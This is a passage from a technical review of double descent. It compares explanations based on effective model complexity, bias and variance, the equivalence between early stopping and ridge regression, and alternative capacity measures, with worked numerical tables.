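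Even if 0.12n is not "well below" n, we can construct examples that meet any fixed threshold for that phrase. Dividing the number of features in each group by ten and multiplying the noise variance by ten leaves the error curve unchanged in the simple sum formula, but the EMC then stays near or below 0.012n. Repeating the change makes the EMC as small a fraction of n as we like.

A better defence is that the hypothesis covers only neural networks and natural data, while this example is a linear model with specially chosen features. But Nakkiran and colleagues use linear models to justify their intuition about the threshold, which weakens this defence. They could also accept that the error sometimes rises for other reasons, but then effective model complexity would no longer be a single explanation for both curves.

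### Bias and variance in the second descent

The two solved models also differ in what lowers the error during the second descent. In the two-rate regression, the bias and variance are:

| Time t | Bias | Variance | Excess risk (noise excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.11 | 0.22 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 2,400 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The second descent over training time comes entirely from falling bias, as the learner picks up the slow signal, while the variance never falls. In equal-variance least squares, the second descent over model size comes instead from falling variance, while the bias rises.

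Heckel and Yilmaz found that in the five-layer convolutional network Nakkiran and colleagues had studied, the variance rose with training time instead of peaking. The second descent must therefore come from the bias, as in the two-rate regression.

The two mechanisms are still closely related in Stephenson and Lee's model, because the slow directions are the ones with the small eigenvalues that cause the model-wise peak. Fitting these directions raises the error if they contain noise and lowers it if they contain clean signal. Stephenson and Lee note that both effects can occur together if the slow directions are only weakly noisy. At p = n, the error would then fall a second time as the learner fits the slow signal, but after very long training even weak noise would make it rise again without limit.

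In random features models, the second descent over training time can have a third cause, which is that the ridge penalty removes the random starting weights.

### Passing the threshold without a rise

Stephenson and Lee see a tension between their ResNet experiments and the hypothesis. They replaced the final layer's weights with estimates of their fully trained values. The network still went from fitting few samples to fitting the whole training set as training continued, but its test error did not descend twice. They call this, strictly speaking, a counterexample. They also saw no double descent with less than 2.5% label noise, although they read the hypothesis as predicting it at every noise level.

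Neither result contradicts the hypothesis as written, which allows the error to rise or fall when the EMC is near n, but both contradict the stronger claim that the error must rise once the EMC passes n. Heckel and Yilmaz removed the double descent from the same kind of network by using layer-specific step sizes, which is further evidence against the stronger claim.

The timing in ResNets still fits the proposal, since the test error peaks near the point where the training error approaches zero. However, a network that learns the wrong labels last also reaches zero training error at about that time, so the timing alone does not distinguish an explanation based on effective model complexity from one based on different learning speeds.

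### Training time as a ridge penalty

Training time is more closely related to the ridge penalty than to model size. Along a direction with input variance s, ridge regression with penalty λ recovers a fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares weight, and gradient flow run for time t recovers a fraction 1 − e^(−st). Setting λ = 1/t makes the two fractions similar, but no choice of λ makes them equal in every direction, because the gradient-flow fraction approaches 1 faster as s increases.

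Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that the average squared distance between the gradient flow estimate at time t and the true weights is at most 1.69 times that for ridge regression with λ = 1/t. This holds for any inputs, any true weights and any t.

The proof compares gradient flow with ridge one direction at a time. Gradient flow never leaves more of the signal unlearned than ridge does, because e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x). The fraction it recovers is at most 1.2985 times the ridge fraction, so its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. The bound does not hold in reverse, because ridge can be far worse than gradient flow. With noiseless labels and st = 10, for example, ridge leaves 9% of the weight unlearned and gradient flow leaves less than 0.01%.

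For inputs of equal variance, the squared distance from the true weights is the excess risk. For unequal variances, Ali and colleagues prove the bound on the excess risk only after averaging over true weights with no preferred direction, and they don't know whether it holds for each fixed set of weights. If each method uses its best setting, the averaged risk of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 samples and 1,000 features, the risk of gradient flow was at most 1.22 times that of ridge at every point on the path, and the two minima differed by 0.4%. Matching the two methods by the length of their weights, instead of by λ = 1/t, reduced the largest difference to 0.5%, and nobody has yet explained why this match is so close.

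The bound for the best settings links training time to the model-wise peak. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that the best penalty removes this peak when the model is trained on random projections of a higher-dimensional Gaussian input. With the best stopping time, the averaged risk therefore stays within 22% of the risk curve for the best penalty, which has no peak.

Gradient flow is also exactly equivalent to a ridge-type penalty whose strength varies between directions. Ali and colleagues show that at time t the penalty in a direction with eigenvalue s is s/(e^(st) − 1). At t = 10, this is 0.095 for s = 0.01 but only 0.00005 for s = 1, whereas ordinary ridge with penalty 1/t applies 0.1 in every direction.

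### Double descent over the penalty

If stopping time and penalty are so similar, weakening the penalty should also produce two descents. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, prove a formula for this curve when there are far more samples than features. A direction that contributes a to the excess risk before training and b after it contributes

a(λ/(s + λ))² + b(s/(s + λ))²

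with penalty λ. In the two-rate example, the excess risk falls from 2 to 1.33 at λ = 0.5, rises to 1.42 near λ = 0.05 and falls to 0.59 at λ = 0.0001. These values are close to those over training time, with a slightly lower hump. The cause is the same as well.

The correspondence is weaker in neural networks. Yilmaz and Heckel trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, and its error descended twice both over training time and as the penalty weakened. Two separate ranges of penalty strength gave the same lowest error, which did not happen with training time. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on data from a noisy linear rule, the error descended twice as the penalty weakened but only once over training time. Penalizing the second layer more strongly than the first removed the double descent. The effect also occurred where a linear approximation of the network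 is inaccurate, so the linear formulas cannot explain it.

### Whether parameter count is the wrong axis

Another view is that double descent over model size comes from measuring size badly. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the experiments of Belkin and colleagues with trees, boosting and random Fourier features. They found that in each experiment the second descent begins exactly where the method of adding parameters changes.

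A single decision tree can't have more leaves than there are training samples, so Belkin and colleagues added more parameters by averaging the predictions of several full-sized trees. The error follows a U or L shape as a fixed number of trees get more leaves, and it falls as more trees of a fixed size are added. The peak occurs where the experiment switches from enlarging the trees to adding more of them, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

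In linear regression the switch is less obvious. When there are more features than the n samples, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as least squares on all n principal components of the training features. Adding features then only improves the components, without increasing the number of fitted dimensions. Curth and colleagues varied the number of components and the number of features separately. Test error followed a U-shaped curve as they added components, and it fell as they added features with the number of components fixed. Alternating between adding components and adding features produced several peaks, and a second descent could occur in models that never fit the training data exactly.

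These experiments show that a second descent does not require interpolation. The eigenvalue explanation still applies to the peak in ordinary least squares, where the switch must happen at p = n. Curth and colleagues describe the two explanations as complementary and find that extra features make the matrix of components better conditioned.

### Effective parameters and the length of the weights

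Curth and colleagues also propose a replacement for parameter count. All their models predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number of parameters is the number of training examples, n, times the average sum of squared weights over a set of inputs. For minimum-norm regression, the value computed on the training inputs stays at n past the threshold, because the prediction for each input equals its own label. The value computed on test inputs falls, and plotting the test error against it turns all three double descents into U-shaped curves. Curth and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

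The new axis depends partly on the error plotted against it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, show that for ridge regression the measure on this axis equals the variance multiplied by n/σ². It therefore diverges at p = n along with the error, which moves the peak to the far end of the axis. Allerbo and Schön likewise object that such measures are implicitly defined by the generalisation error.

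The measure also excludes bias. In equal-variance least squares, models with 0.5 and 2 features per sample both have n effective parameters, but with r² = 5 and σ² = 1 their excess risks are 1 and 3.5.

Wang and colleagues instead plot the risk against the squared length L of the fitted weights. For equal-variance least squares, with the noise excluded,

excess risk = L − r² for p < n,

excess risk = √((L − r² + σ²)² + 4r²σ²) − σ² for p > n.

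The first formula gives a straight line and the second a hyperbola, with its minimum at L = r² − σ² provided r is larger than σ. Both L and the risk go to infinity at the threshold, so the plot of risk against L has two branches and no peak between them. In random features models past the threshold, the risk increases linearly with L, and widening the network lowers both.

Wang and colleagues conclude that at equal length, the overparameterised model always has the lower risk. Their calculations for random features support this, but their formulas for equal-variance least squares give the opposite result. With r² = 5, σ² = 1 and L = 6, the excess risk is 1 for the underparameterised model and 3.9 for the overparameterised one. They do not claim that length is the best measure of capacity.

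The peak remains under other measures of complexity. Wang and colleagues find that double descent persists when they plot the risk against degrees of freedom, a standard measure of how many parameters a ridge model effectively fits. Allerbo and Schön measure complexity as one minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two inputs. For p independent Gaussian features of equal variance, this is 1 − 1/p, which increases with p, so the risk still peaks.

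Effective dimensionality counts the directions in which the training loss curves strongly, and researchers disagree about how it changes past interpolation. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that it rises until interpolation and then falls, both in a ResNet-18 and in a linear model. Curth and colleagues object that it does not fall past p = n in linear regression. The theorem on singular values supports their objection when features are added without rescaling, because a new feature then cannot lower the nonzero eigenvalues.

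Applying the new axes to training time gives a further test of whether the two descents share a cause. For the two-rate regression, the values are:

| Time t | Squared length of the weights | Effective parameters per sample | Excess risk (noise excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 441 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 2,400 | 911 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

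Both measures rise throughout training, so the error still descends twice when plotted against either one. They remove the model-wise peak only because they peak at the threshold, and neither peaks during training here. The broader idea of Curth and colleagues fits this case better than their measure does. Training moves first along one axis, the fast features, and then along another, the slow features, and the error has a separate U shape along each.
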